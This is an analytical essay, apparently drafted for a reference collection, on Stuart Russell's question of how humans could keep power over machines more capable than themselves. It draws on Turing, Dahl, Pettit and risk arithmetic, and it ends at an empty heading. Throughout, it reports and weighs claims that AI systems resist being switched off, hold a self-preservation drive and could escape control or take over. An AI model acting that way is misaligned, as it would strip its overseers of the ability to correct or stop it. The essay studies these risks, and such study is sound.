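# Can humans keep power over machines more powerful than themselves? Stuart Russell's question and the case for stopping until it is answered

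## The question and its origin

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that aims to build machines capable of intelligent behaviour. AI researchers have mostly asked how to build such machines, but Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks what happens to people if they succeed. In an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* he asked, "How do you retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings?" He added that a positive answer seems extraordinarily difficult to come up with.

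The wording has barely changed in years. In his 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell labelled nearly the same sentence "Turing's point", after the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a United States Senate forum that this problem had been the focus of his research for a decade and was not purely technological. Each version uses the verb "retain" or "maintain". People hold the power now and will design the machines, so they start from a strong position, and the difficulty is keeping it.

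Russell asks this question as an AI researcher. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than 1,500 universities use as a textbook, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. His expertise doesn't make him right, but it does mean his worry can't be put down to ignorance of how the machines work.

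In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) starts from the observation that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species. He then predicts that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that humans will have to keep power over things far more powerful than themselves, where power means roughly the ability to get what one wants regardless of what others want. A sceptic can deny that intelligence is what put humans in charge, or that anyone will build such systems.

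Russell supports the prediction with a physical argument and an economic one. He first asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He then supposes that general-purpose AI raises everyone on Earth to a living standard that only about the top eighth of Americans now exceed. World output would rise from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year, and the extra $674 trillion a year, discounted at 5 percent, has a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since Russell sets aside the political and economic obstacles, but even a hundredth of that value would far exceed what anyone spends on AI research. He therefore treats "What if we succeed?" as a practical question.

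### Turing in 1951

The worry is older than the field of artificial intelligence, which dates from 1956. Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC made at its Manchester studio. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He said that intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs, but that they would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He also said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control".

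Russell often quotes those lines, usually with an ellipsis in the middle. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of Turing's humour, quotes the whole passage, including the missing sentence, in which Turing argues that the machines would not die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. So Turing expected machines to accumulate ability and share it in a way that mortal people cannot. This is a reason to think that machines would get ahead and stay ahead, but it doesn't explain why being cleverer would put them in control. On that point, Turing offered only a reference to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which imagines a country that has banned its machines.

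Turing (1951) discussed the idea of switching machines off in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on 15 May on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow radio service. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports an estimate that the service's typical broadcast reached about 90,000 people. Most of the talk defended the view that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Turing also answered an objection from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He agreed that a machine can do only what we order, but saw no need to suppose that we know the consequences of our orders when we give them. For Russell's purposes, this may be more useful than the remark about switching machines off, because it locates the danger in a machine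 that works exactly as instructed.

Near the end of the broadcast Turing supposed that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and said that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. In AI Podcast Clips' *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI* Russell says that Turing was wrong about the switch, since a sufficiently intelligent machine would not let anyone use it. That seems a little hard on Turing, who wrote "even if we could" and so granted the switch for the sake of argument. Whatever Turing meant, an off switch answers Russell's question only if the machine lets people use it.

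Gonçalves reads Turing's 1951 talks as satire, aimed above all at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power, though he also thinks Turing believed the machines were possible. On this reading, Turing even hoped the machines would help spread power more evenly. That is hard to reconcile with Russell's remark to the Senate forum that Turing viewed the problem of control as insoluble. Turing predicted that machines would take over, but he gave no argument that nobody could prevent it, and he may not have entirely regretted the prospect.

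Russell also uses the date to answer people who think talk of extinction is a way to push up share prices. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he points out that in 1951 there were no technology companies for Turing to hold stock in. This is a fair reply to the charge that the idea began as marketing, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true or why any particular company repeats it today.

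Two of Turing's contemporaries contributed ideas that the later argument relies on. Norbert Wiener, a founder of the theory of automatic control, saw Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play better than Samuel did. According to Russell, this led Wiener to conclude that people must be certain that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. Such a machine, he concluded, would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

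### Agents, general intelligence and today's models

AI researchers call anything that perceives and acts an agent. Russell counts humans, robots, corporations and even thermostats. A chess program is an agent in a very small world. An agent could gain power over people if it acts in the same world as they do and performs well at many kinds of task.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant kind of mental work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans, alone or together, in nearly every field. Russell's question is about superintelligence, but he doubts that much time would pass between the two. Abilities do not all improve together. For example, a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. By the time a system matches people at the things it does worst, it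 will almost certainly be far beyond them at others, because computers have such an advantage in speed, memory and how fast they can take in data. In *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, an interview with Amitabh Sinha of the *Indian Express*, Russell described AGI itself as essentially "a superhuman brain".

The systems that now come closest to generality are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each is a neural network, which Russell describes as a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the result, and the network learns to imitate the people who wrote the text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network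 produces answers or actions, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score may reflect what users like, and in ERR's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, Russell traces chatbots' habit of flattery to this kind of scoring. The score may also come from tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems or pieces of software.

Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and this has changed Russell's account of where the danger comes from. In 2022 he worried, as Wiener had, about machines pursuing fixed objectives that people had specified slightly wrong. A year later he told the Senate forum that language models make the situation worse, because their makers do not know what objectives the models have, if any. He thinks models that imitate human text are likely to acquire the aims of the people who wrote it, such as staying alive, getting rich and gaining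 power. This is only a guess, since a network can learn to predict what an ambitious person would write without becoming ambitious. Only the behaviour of actual systems can show how far imitating people leads a model to share their aims.

### How capable systems are in late 2026

In 2022 Russell could still call the language understanding of such systems brittle and often parrot-like, and deny that AGI was close, but that description no longer fits. The change is clearest in mathematics. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports Russell as saying that one OpenAI system solved about 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within days. Russell was relaying someone else's result, so the count deserves some caution. NDTV reports a separate case, in which a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to solve one of the most famous open problems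 in the subject. Training can exploit the fact that a proof is either valid or not, so success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to running a company or a ministry. The systems can now also act as well as converse. Russell told Sinha that "agentic" versions can send an email instead of advising on one, log on to a website to make a transaction, and buy and sell shares.

Russell's statements differ on whether this will lead to AGI soon. He told Sinha there was about a 75 percent chance that the present effort would fail because of current technical limitations. Later, at a summit in India, he discussed much shorter timelines. Mint reports "one to four years" as his own view, whereas Hindustan Times, reporting the same conversation, attributes a range of 2027 to 2030 to the heads of the AI companies and reports Russell adding that they see more of the latest models than he does.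 The second version is more detailed and easier to reconcile with what he told Sinha. Russell's question is about what happens if the effort succeeds, whenever that is, and a one-in-four chance of success within some years would be ample reason to want an answer in advance.

### Consciousness and misuse

In CNN's *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023), Russell said that nobody in the field can answer questions about machine consciousness and that they are irrelevant to whether AI threatens humanity. He thinks a great many people have been misled by films about dangerous machines, which tend to focus on the moment when the machine becomes conscious. In his Senate statement, he uses chess to explain why consciousness is irrelevant to the threat. A person who loses to a chess program loses because the program is more competent, whether or not it experiences anything. The same holds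 for a contest over electricity or money. People's chances of overruling a machine depend on what it can do and what it is disposed to do, although consciousness could matter a great deal to what they owe it.

People have long confused whether machines can think with what they can do. Jones found a review of Turing's May broadcast in which the critic, Martin Armstrong, disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he considered it a misuse of words. Armstrong may have been right about the word, but that would not have helped him against a machine that could plan better than he could. Russell sometimes makes the distinction hard to keep. In recent interviews he says that AI systems have a "self-preservation instinct" and believe their existence matters more than that of humans. His argument requires only that such phrases describe how systems behave when someone is about to switch them off.

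Misuse is a separate problem. When someone misuses a machine, it does what its operator wants, and the danger comes from the operator. Russell's question concerns machines that even an operator with excellent intentions may be unable to correct or stop. Solving one problem would not solve the other. Russell made this point to CNN by asking what would stop "Dr. Evil" from building unsafe AI, even if researchers understood how to build perfectly safe general-purpose AI.

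The two problems overlap when a villain removes the safeguards from a very capable system, because he may be unable to control it either. In Russell's version, the villain wants to take over the world and ends up destroying it. A method for keeping power over machines would therefore have to be used by everyone able to build them. Russell compares enforcing this to a hugely magnified version of the fight against malicious software, and he sees no grounds for optimism in the record of that fight so far. His 2020 slides list misuse among the problems that are "completely unsolved".

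## What "power", "control" and "forever" mean

Russell defines power as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". He says this meaning is clear within the "standard model" of AI, his name for building machines that pursue a fixed objective people give them. The definition is harder to apply to a person who doesn't know what she wants or who changes her mind every week, because there is no fixed objective to compare with the outcome.

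### A farmer, a machine and a dam

Suppose a farmer and a machine can both operate a dam above a valley. The farmer wants to keep the valley dry and grow wheat there. The machine runs a power station, and its objective requires a flooded valley. If the farmer has power in Russell's sense, the valley stays dry whatever the machine aims at or does. The valley floods whatever the farmer does if the machine has power instead, so at most one of them can have power over the valley.

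Now suppose the machine is more powerful than the farmer, meaning that it prevails when they clash. For her to have power over it, she would have to prevail in those same clashes, which is a contradiction that better engineering can't remove. Russell's doubts about his own question rest on an argument of this kind.

The contradiction disappears if the machine's objective also requires a dry valley, because then both can succeed. But the farmer may still lack power, because "regardless" in Russell's definition covers objectives the machine doesn't currently have, and she might lose her wheat if its objective changed. She would have power only if she could keep the valley dry even if the machine opposed her, for example with a valve it could not reach.

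With such a valve, the farmer could have power over the valley even if the machine outmatched her at everything else. There is a contradiction only if both are said to have power over the same outcome, and "more powerful" usually summarizes power over many different outcomes. Whether people could keep a valve out of reach of something much cleverer than they are is a factual question that definitions can't settle.

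### Power over someone

Russell's definition covers power to do things, but his question is about power over an entity. Someone can have one without the other. A hermit who grows his own food has plenty of power to live as he likes but no power over anybody.

*The Concept of Power*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl, defines A as having power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They all do so, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn off when it would normally go straight ahead does have power over the drivers.

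Dahl measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something when A tries to bring it about, minus the probability that B does it when A doesn't try. For example, a student might have a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 percent if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over whether the student reads the book is then 0.98. The number can be negative, as with a father whose requests to mow the lawn always make his son go swimming instead.

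Dahl applied his definition only to relations among people, but it extends easily to machines. A person's power to stop a machine would be the chance that it stops when she orders it to, minus the chance that it would stop without the order. This calculation doesn't depend on which of them is cleverer, so a person could in principle have power over a more capable machine. The machine could have power over her at the same time, by getting her to do things she would not otherwise have done.

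Dahl also doubted that anyone could add up a person's power into a single total. He could make ten students stay for a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without deciding to treat the two relationships as comparable. By the same reasoning, calling a machine "more powerful than people" means little unless we say what it is more powerful at.

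Dahl's street corner example shows why a machine's obedience may not show that its owner has power over it. If the machine already does everything she would ask for, her orders make no difference. To test her power, she would have to order something that it would not otherwise do. She may still have another kind of power. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares several definitions, including one that equates power with the ability to restrict outcomes. An owner who never gives an order has this kind of power if she chose a design that makes certain actions impossible.

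Formal authority is different from power. Dahl describes a company whose president announces policies that the top officials immediately carry out, but the head of sales suggested every one of them to him beforehand. The president has the authority, but the head of sales seems to run the company. Someone who signs whatever a machine recommends could end up in the president's position. The president may still have a veto that he has never needed, and he can find out by refusing a suggestion and seeing what happens.

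### Directing, stopping, benefiting and being safe

People use "control" loosely for four different things. A person may be able to direct a system, meaning she can get it to do what she chooses. She may be able to stop it. She may benefit from what it does, and she may be safe from it, meaning it is unlikely to harm her. In ordinary life, people often have some of these without the others.

A patient under general anaesthetic cannot direct the surgeon or stop the operation. She agreed to it in advance, but once she is unconscious her wishes count only if the surgeon respects them. She still expects to benefit, and she is fairly safe. Other people in the operating theatre are watching, and a surgeon who harms his patients can lose his licence or go to prison. So her safety depends largely on people who understand surgery about as well as the surgeon does. If a machine were more capable than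 everyone, no person could oversee it in this way.

The patient's case also shows why an ability to stop may be of little use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Tom O'Shea's argument that sick people can be at the mercy of others who never interfere with them, because those others can fail to help. If people relied on machines for food and medicine, they might be able to switch the machines off but not dare to.

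A small child can't direct or stop a parent either, although crying gives the child some power in Dahl's sense. Most children still benefit from their parents' care and are safe with them. This arrangement is easier to accept because it ends as children grow up and become about as capable as their parents, but there is no reason to expect people to catch up with a superintelligence.

Shareholders are in almost the opposite position. Together they can replace a company's directors or wind the company up, so they can stop it and set its broad direction, though managers make nearly all the decisions. Even with this control they may not benefit, because the company may lose money. They are fairly safe, since they can usually lose no more than they invested and can sell their shares if they dislike the managers. This is mildly encouraging, because shareholders keep some power over people who know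 far more about the business than they do. But they rely on courts and auditors to enforce their rights, and people in a world run by machines would have no equivalent of selling their shares.

Russell makes a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Economists study how an employer can get an employee who has his own interests to act in the employer's interest. Russell says people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, and he proposes robots that have no interests of their own. People would be better off than shareholders if engineers could build such machines, but might be much worse off if engineers tried and failed, because they would face a rival far more capable than any manager.

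Power in Russell's sense requires control, the ability to direct, correct or stop a system even when it would act otherwise if left alone. People could be safe from machines and benefit from them without having this control, because safety and benefit may depend on what the machines happen to aim at. Benefiting from machines may even weaken people's control. Russell imagines people becoming "lotus eaters", who grow feebler as machines take over the management of civilisation. The machines might offer to stand back so that people had to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, and Russell fears that people would design machines to be a little more helpful than was good for them.

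### A kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to think that losing control to machines would be bad even if they treated people well. He draws on a Roman idea of freedom, in which a slave is unfree however much latitude the master allows. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will in the other's choices, even if it never does so. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. Even with this latitude, the worker lacks liberty, because the freedom to speak depends on the employer's will.

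Pettit separates two reasons to worry about someone who could interfere. The first is that interference may be likely, and this worry rises and falls with the probability. The second is being under that person's power, which remains a reason to worry however unlikely interference is. Pettit applies the second reason only to agents that already exist and have the power. The possibility that such an agent may appear one day is a worry only in proportion to its likelihood. So before anyone has built a superintelligence, the risk is the only reason to worry, but once one exists and has power over people, they would have a complaint even if the risk of interference were tiny.

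A machine could dominate people in this sense. For Pettit, an agent is a system that reliably brings about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. To dominate, an agent must also be aware of its power to interfere. A very capable machine might well meet both conditions.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's earlier work to a superintelligence that cares about people. He argues that people would be its pets, however kindly it treated them. The machine might ask people what they want and listen to the answers, as a good government does. But citizens can also contest what their government does and, in the last resort, overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. To preserve people's freedom, he argues, the machine would have to be unable to act against their interests,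 not just unwilling. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and he adds that permanently setting a machine's motives could also lock in a mistaken idea of what people's interests are.

A common objection to Pettit's account is that it finds domination everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours and a carer who could push a frail person down the stairs. Pettit accepts that even loving parents dominate their children where there is no law. One reply is to count only what someone can do without penalty. A carer can still hurt someone where abuse is illegal, but risks punishment. This reply works well for giants and carers, but not for a superintelligence that nobody can punish. The objection is therefore weaker against Sparrow's argument than against some of Pettit's everyday cases.

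In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning would apply equally to a perfectly good God, so anyone who would like such a God to exist must reject part of that reasoning. He also imagines two futures in which a rich and decadent humanity decides to attack alien civilisations. Humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life if the machine can't act against human interests, whereas a machine that can do so prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more.

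These cases show that some loss of freedom can be worth accepting, although it remains a loss. But the machines and parents in them interfere for the right reasons, and Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would. If people misjudged the machine and handed over control, they would have no way to correct the mistake. So anyone who accepts Luck's argument still has good reason to keep control, at least until they have excellent evidence about the machine.

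### "Forever" in numbers

A small yearly risk becomes a large one if it continues long enough. Suppose people have control today, and each year that they still have it, they face the same probability *p* of losing it for good. The chance that they still have it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance that they still have control after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

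| Yearly risk of losing control | Still in control after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These yearly risks are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true figure. For people to be 99 percent confident of keeping control for 1,000 years, the yearly risk of losing it, from all machines combined, would have to be about 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 systems could each escape control independently, the yearly risk from each would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

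If the yearly risk of losing control stays constant, the chance of still having control falls towards zero over time, however small the risk is. But people might keep control forever if the risk keeps falling. For example, if it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to only 2 percent, and the chance of never losing control is about 98 percent. More generally, people have a chance of keeping control forever only if the yearly risks over the whole future add up to a finite total.

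Not every falling risk meets this condition. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the total grows without limit, and people eventually lose control. But the total grows so slowly that they would still have a 93 percent chance of being in control after 1,000 years. In practice, how low the risk gets and how soon matter more than whether it meets the condition. If the risk started at 1 percent, halved each year for five years and then stayed at about 0.03 percent a year, the chance of still having control after 1,000 years would be about 72 percent.

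The risk from AI would halve every year only if people learned to control machines faster than the machines became harder to control. Good engineering often reduces a product's failure rate over time, but the product doesn't usually become more intelligent meanwhile. The risk from AI could rise for years before it fell, or it could never fall.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the calculation. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 0.5 percent, and a constant risk of that size would leave people with less than a 1 percent chance of keeping control for 1,000 years. But their actual chance is about 50 percent, because they will almost certainly keep control if the lower figure is right. Projecting an average of experts' yearly estimates over centuries would therefore understate the chance of keeping control. The long-term outlook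 depends mainly on the probability that the yearly risk is very low.

### Whether "forever" is too much to ask

Nobody can be 99 percent confident that a particular constitution, church or army will last 1,000 years, yet people still found governments. It might therefore seem unfair to hold AI to a standard that nobody applies to anything else.

The usual reply is that people can recover from most failures of institutions but could not recover from this one. When a government falls, people can set up another. Sparrow quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying in 1970, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back."

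Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of losing control each year they have it, and a 10 percent chance of regaining it each year they don't. Over the long run, they would be in control about 91 percent of the time. If they could never regain it, the same 1 percent risk would eventually leave them without control for good. So the reply gives a sound reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than governments, if the loss really would be permanent.

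Minsky said only that a loss of control "might" be permanent. A superintelligence that worked to keep its position could probably do so, but a less capable system might escape control and then break down or run out of money. The table describes permanent losses, so it excludes cases where engineers regain control after a week. Counting such incidents doesn't give the yearly risk of a permanent loss, although a growing number of them would be a bad sign.

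Insisting on zero risk would be unreasonable, even for a permanent loss. Humanity could also end through nuclear war or disease, and once the risk from AI was far below those risks, reducing it further would add little to people's chances. People also don't need to secure the whole future at the start. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent would be far too high to accept for 1,000 years, but over 20 years it adds up to only about 2 percent. As long as people still have control, they can use those years to find a better method, or stop if they don't find one. This works only if they notice a rise in the risk while they can still act on it.

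## Why Russell doubts that the question has an answer

Russell usually presents his worry as a problem and leaves his audience to see how hard it is. Getting from the problem to the answer "no" takes four premises:

1. Intelligence gives humans their power over the world and over other species.
2. People will build machines more intelligent than humans.
3. Those machines will be more powerful than humans.
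4. A weaker party cannot hold power indefinitely over a stronger one whose aims differ from its own.

If all four premises are true, people cannot keep power forever over machines whose aims differ from theirs. Russell published the first two in 2022 and concluded only that humanity faces a problem. Russell (2024) added the third in *AI*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, reasoning that if people's power comes from their intelligence, more intelligent systems must have more power. He left the fourth unstated, perhaps because it sounds too obvious.

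The premise is less obvious once "stronger" has a definite meaning. If the stronger party is whichever one prevails in a clash, as with the farmer and the machine, the premise is true by definition, and the argument depends on whether more intelligent machines would prevail. If "stronger" means cleverer or better equipped, the premise is a claim about the world with apparent counterexamples, since weaker parties have sometimes ruled stronger ones. An argument that switches between the two meanings proves nothing. Under either meaning, much depends on how far intelligence decides who wins.

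### Gorillas and chess

Russell calls the problem of making something more intelligent than one's own species "the gorilla problem", because the ancestors of gorillas did this a few million years ago. Gorillas now survive only where humans leave them room. Few people wish them any harm, but people cleared the forests where gorillas lived for timber and farmland. So a species can lose power over its own future to another species that wishes it no harm.

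An obvious weakness of the comparison is that gorillas did not design humans. They couldn't have chosen what humans would want or prevented their development, but people can do both with machines. Russell relies on this difference himself. In his 2024 talk he complained that safety researchers treat AI systems as if they had arrived in an alien spaceship and now had to be made safe, which he considers hopeless. He wants engineers to build machines that are safe from the start. People's advantage over gorillas therefore depends on how they build the machines. Developers who train a network without understanding what it has learned use less of that advantage than they could.

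Russell's other favourite comparison is with chess. He told Sinha that humanity would lose a conflict with an AI it could not control, just as he loses when he plays chess against a machine. Chess shows what superior skill can do when the rules make everything else equal. But people would start a contest with machines at an advantage, because they own the power stations, the factories and the data centres. Even in chess, a program left with only its king cannot win however well it plays, since a lone king can't deliver checkmate.

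The chess comparison fits better, though, as people give AI systems more control over resources. In 2023 Russell pointed out to the Senate forum that AI systems could already buy goods and services, including DNA synthesis, and hire people to do things for them. In September 2026 he told NDTV that people were also giving AI systems increasing control over physical resources, such as chemical factories, and that he expected vast armies of robots to follow.

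In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Russell answers people who say they would just switch a dangerous machine off. He says they could no more do that than beat the champion Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. That is how to win at Go, but the advice is useless to someone who can't work out which squares are right. Still, anyone with access to AlphaGo's computers could have unplugged it in the middle of a game, because all it could do was choose moves. Russell's comparison holds for a machine that can act outside the game and has worked out that someone may try to unplug it.

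### Does intelligence bring power?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and in 2022 he called a single scale of intelligence "completely inapplicable" to machines. But he denies that this makes the phrase meaningless. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it.

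This is a good answer to Kelly because it shows that one species can dominate another without beating it at everything. People can therefore worry about machines without believing that intelligence falls on a single scale. But the answer assumes that humans dominate chimpanzees because of their intelligence, and critics can dispute that too.

Power also depends on numbers, resources and the ability to cooperate. People today are probably born no cleverer than people were 50,000 years ago, but they have far more power over the world because people accumulated knowledge, multiplied, and learned to work together in very large groups. One person alone in a forest without tools has little power over chimpanzees, and the cleverest people don't usually run countries or armies. It is more accurate to say that intelligence allowed humans to acquire power over a long time, with a great deal of help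 from each other.

Machines would need much less time for some of this. Russell notes that a general-purpose AI system would start with access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. Copying would make it easy to have many such systems, and Turing had already seen that machines could share what they learn. The comparison with presidents and generals doesn't help much either, because the differences in ability among people are probably tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

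At first, machines would have only the resources and access that people give them, or that they can steal or talk people into giving them. Even a brilliant plan for a factory is useless to a machine that can't get anyone to build it. Some things also can't be found out by thinking alone. A new drug, for example, still needs trials, which take time.

So a more intelligent machine is plausibly more powerful if it is widely connected to the world, but this is doubtful if it is not. Russell's critics sometimes cite only unconnected machines. Some argue, for example, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, which Russell lists among the arguments that hardly merit refutation. A calculator is harmless partly because it has one narrow skill and partly because it is connected to nothing. The companies building AI systems are trying to give them broader skills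 and more connections at the same time.

In September 2026 Russell used chimpanzees to make a different point. He told NDTV that they could not understand how humans might make them extinct, because they can't comprehend such things as nuclear weapons. In the same way, people might not understand the risk from a superintelligence until it was too late. If he is right, it isn't reassuring that nobody can describe exactly how machines would win. A good chess player can be sure of losing to a stronger one without knowing which move will decide the game.

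But if nobody can comprehend the danger, nobody can check how large it is either, and anyone could fill a gap in the argument by supposing that the machine would think of something. Russell did this in November, when he suggested to NDTV that machines might find a way to turn off the sun for a few days or remove all the oxygen from the atmosphere. He gave no mechanism for either. His case is stronger when he talks about DNA synthesis and chemical factories, because people can check how much access machines have to these and decide whether to reduce it.

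### Will anyone build such machines?

Some researchers have denied that superhuman AI is possible. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Russell cited a claim in a report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and probably not even possible. He found no arguments or evidence for this in the report, and compared the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure for cancer.

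His own case rests partly on neuroscience. He told Sinha that nothing found so far contradicts the century-old theory that the brain works by signals passing between neurons. That fits his earlier point that some other arrangement of atoms could surely outperform the brain. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says people can't find such an arrangement, though it doesn't show that they will.

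A more modest doubt concerns today's methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them, thinks large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, and in 2024 Russell agreed that they may be a detour. His co-author Norvig disagreed because he thought researchers already had the basic template, as the Wright brothers did for the aeroplane. In early 2026, Russell still thought AGI was several major breakthroughs away, according to Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*. He said he had never accepted that larger language models and more computing power would be enough for real intelligence.

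The mathematical results of late 2026 make this harder to maintain. The problem that Claude reportedly helped to solve is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 160 years. The mathematician Levent Alpoge announced the proof on 20 November. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that the proof has passed several important computer checks and that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. A system built on a language model has apparently helped to do something that the best human mathematicians had failed to do.

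This makes LeCun's doubt less comforting. It doesn't refute him, because a mathematician worked with the machine and mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, calls AI research much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis. If he is right, language models could help find the breakthroughs they lack, which might then come quite soon. But AI research depends on expensive experiments as well as cleverness, and Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps.

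In any case, LeCun doubts only one route to machines more powerful than humans, whereas the premise is that people will build them by some route. Russell told Sinha that if the current effort failed, he expected about another decade of little progress. That delay would hardly matter, because the question is whether humans can keep power over such machines forever.

People could also decide not to build such machines. In 2022 Russell wrote that the momentum of AI development "appears unstoppable". Four years later he reminded Sinha that biologists had cloned sheep but societies had chosen not to clone humans. As he also said, the value of AGI is a much stronger incentive than the value of cloning ever was. But the forecast that people will build these machines is about their own choices, so they can still prove it wrong.

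### Where the conflict of aims comes in

Chess is a misleading model of life with machines because its rules guarantee that one player's win is the other's loss. Russell assumed the same opposition when he told Sinha that an AI people cannot control is in direct conflict with them. But a lack of control doesn't imply conflict, since people don't control the weather on Jupiter and aren't in conflict with it. A machine could be beyond anyone's control and still have no goals that people would object to.

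Russell is more careful elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, which summarizes an earlier version of his argument, attributes the risk to machines that make very good decisions and have values that don't quite match those of humans. Both conditions are necessary, since a machine that shared people's aims would have no reason to fight them.

Shared aims wouldn't give people power, as the farmer's case showed. But a machine's aims might also include letting people overrule it. People could then hold power over a stronger machine because the machine wanted them to, and the four premises don't rule this out. In his own research, Russell looks for machines of roughly this kind.

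The psychologist Steven Pinker and LeCun both dispute this step of the argument. Pinker says that people who fear AI are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and LeCun says that machines will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds it in. If they are right, people might have little to fear even from machines vastly more powerful than themselves. Russell replies that a machine with any objective will try to survive, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Experiments can partly settle whether real machines behave like this.

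People disagree with each other, so no machine could share all their aims. Russell thinks perfect agreement between machines and people is impossible even in principle. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his interview with the technology publication The Information, reports that he described machines that know exactly what people want as an unattainable goal. He also said he regretted introducing, in 2014, the idea of aligning machines' goals, because people took it to mean that engineers should align a machine perfectly and then leave it to run.

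So some difference in aims will always remain, and Russell's earlier argument gives a reason to think that even a small difference can do great harm. If an objective mentions only some of the things that people care about, a machine that pursues it very well will often push the others to extremes. For instance, a machine told only to get a passenger to the airport quickly has no reason to avoid hitting pedestrians. The danger grows as the machine gets better at its job, unless the passenger can still tell it to stop.

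### What Russell has concluded, year by year

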